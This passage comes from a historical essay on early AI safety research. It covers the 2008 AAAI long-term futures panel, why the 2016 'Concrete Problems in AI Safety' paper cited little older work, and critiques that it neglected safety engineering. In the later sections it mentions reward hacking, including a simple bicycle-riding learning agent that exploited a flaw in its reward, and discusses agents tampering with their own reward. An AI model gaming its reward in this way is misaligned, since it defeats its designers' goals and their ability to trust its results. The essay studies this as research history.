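which means that the system S meets the specification R with probability p, provided that assumption A holds. A mathematical proof has p = 1, but only under assumptions about how the program will run. A test campaign has a lower p and assumes that the test conditions are at least as demanding as real use. If two results have the same assumption and are independent, an engineer can multiply them, so two claims with a probability of 0.99 give about 0.98 for both.

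This language would have been useful for comparing Gordon's proofs with Zakrzewski's random tests. But Sheldon and Mili hadn't yet applied it to learning systems, and they needed the same independence assumption that had failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment. None of their 14 references is from the 2002 symposium.

Dragos Margineantu, one of the 2004 organisers, helped to run a follow-up in 2006. *Testing of Deployable Learning & Decision Systems*, by Wagstaff, Drummond and Margineantu, announced a workshop on assessing learning systems in real tasks. It would also cover safety-critical uses and the stability of online learning. With funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency, SRI hosted a separate meeting the same year on adaptive systems that people could trust.

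Even researchers with closely related interests missed each other's work. In her interview with MIRI, Spears listed the group at the University of Southern California as one of three main offshoots of her own research. The earliest paper she knew of from that group on Asimov-style agents dated from 2006, although Pynadath and Tambe had published one in 2001.

### The panel that had everyone in the room

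In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists 25 members, including Etzioni, Spears, Tambe, Andrew Ng and Sheila McIlraith, who later worked on planning without side effects. The panel's tasks included considering research guidelines, and policies that might constrain how autonomous systems behave.

Horvitz (2014) explains in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures split into three groups, on the near term, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical questions. Horvitz and Selman published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in August 2009. When MIRI's interviewer asked Spears about a final report, Spears had not heard of one.

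Bart Selman, the other chair, later said in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel modelled its Asilomar meeting on a 1975 conference about the risks of recombinant DNA. He said the members generally felt that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

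Horvitz traces the One Hundred Year Study to the panel, but that study was a long-term effort to follow AI's effects on society, and it didn't give researchers a list of technical problems to solve. Spears told MIRI that safe adaptation was "low-hanging fruit" and that DARPA and other agencies had said they wanted to fund it. She also thought that autonomy was already outpacing safety, and suggested shut-off mechanisms with no internet connection and a certificate for safe autonomous products.

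In 2015 thousands of people signed an open letter on making AI beneficial, and Stuart Russell and colleagues set out research priorities in an accompanying document. They name the AAAI panel as an earlier effort with similar motives. Amodei and colleagues cite both the letter and the priorities document, and say the latter covers accidents more briefly than their own paper, along with several other topics.

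### Why did so little get through?

The reference list shows which papers the 2016 team cited, but not which ones they had read. They say they set older work aside because Weld and Etzioni dealt mainly with classical planning and because formal verification often isn't feasible for modern machine learning. Both reasons amount to saying that the older methods depended on hand-built models. This explanation is the best supported, and it fits most of the uncited papers. For example, Gordon's proofs need a plan that a program can search, and Perkins and Barto's method needs a Lyapunov function.

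That explanation doesn't fit the bicycle study or the theorem on potentials. Both came from reinforcement learning, and an agent can learn from a potential without a model of its surroundings. It is plausible, though only conjecture, that readers saw both as work on faster learning. Neither title mentions safety, so someone looking for earlier safety research would have had little reason to open them.

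Separate venues can explain some of the gaps, because flight-control engineers published with aerospace societies and safety assessors at their own conferences. The workshops of 2004 and 2006, however, took place at a conference that machine learning researchers attended, and the AAAI panel put several of the central people on one committee, but neither made much difference to what others cited.

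The change to deep learning probably mattered more. Over half the references in the 2016 paper were less than three years old, in a field whose methods had changed quickly. Amodei and colleagues say that nobody had tested the older risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks, though some should work in principle. A researcher in 2016 could reasonably doubt that a method for a tank with a few variables would help an agent that learned from images. That doubt was a reason to test the old methods, and the paper suggests adapting several of them.

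Researchers also had different ideas of what was at stake. Butler and Finelli worried about airliners, and Pynadath and Tambe about meetings. The 2016 paper addressed readers who had heard warnings about superintelligence. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, introduced the paper by saying that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He meant the risks that had received public attention, and he had a point about those. But NASA had already flown a fighter with a learning controller, and pilot B had felt it oscillate. If the 2016 team thought of earlier AI safety mainly as a debate about superintelligence, they had less reason to look for it in flight-test reports. The citations are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it.

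"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because they mostly arise with complex agents in complex environments. This is partly right, since an agent needs some sophistication to tamper with its own reward. But the agent that learned to ride a bicycle was very simple and still exploited a flaw in its reward.

### Did the agenda neglect safety engineering?

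*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, matches three of the 2016 paper's five problems with real cases and looks for what existing frameworks don't adequately address in each case. Raji and Dobbe describe the 2016 paper as a survey of 170 papers, which makes it sound more systematic than it was. Its 170 references include econometrics from 1949 and a recording of someone running their own code inside Super Mario World.

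Critics also object that the agenda neglected safety engineering, and real accidents partly support them. The 2016 paper sorts accidents by what went wrong with the objective, the feedback or the learning, whereas Leveson's definition of an accident doesn't depend on where the cause lies. In the Uber crash, the unstable classifications might count as distributional shift. But the disabled emergency braking and the failure to provide for people crossing away from a crosswalk don't fit well under any of the paper's five headings, though a hazard analysis would cover both.

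The best reply is that safety engineering needs a specification, and the systems of 2016 didn't have one. Amodei and colleagues cite a talk by the computer scientist Percy Liang called "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI". If nobody can write down what counts as a clean office, an engineer can't verify that a robot will produce one, and an assessor using the usual methods has nothing to check the robot against. Amodei and colleagues also say that a general method against side effects wouldn't replace extensive testing or designers' careful thought about how each system might fail.

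This is a good defence against the charge that they ignored formal verification, but it works less well for the rest of safety engineering. An analyst can ask what happens if the robot puts a wet mop near a socket without first defining a clean office, and a circuit breaker works regardless of how the robot learned to mop. Leveson's work starts from losses that people want to avoid, and Sha's monitor requires very little information about the controller it supervises. Both were available in 2016. In 2025 Winther and Fredriksen still thought that researchers were neglecting this kind of protection.
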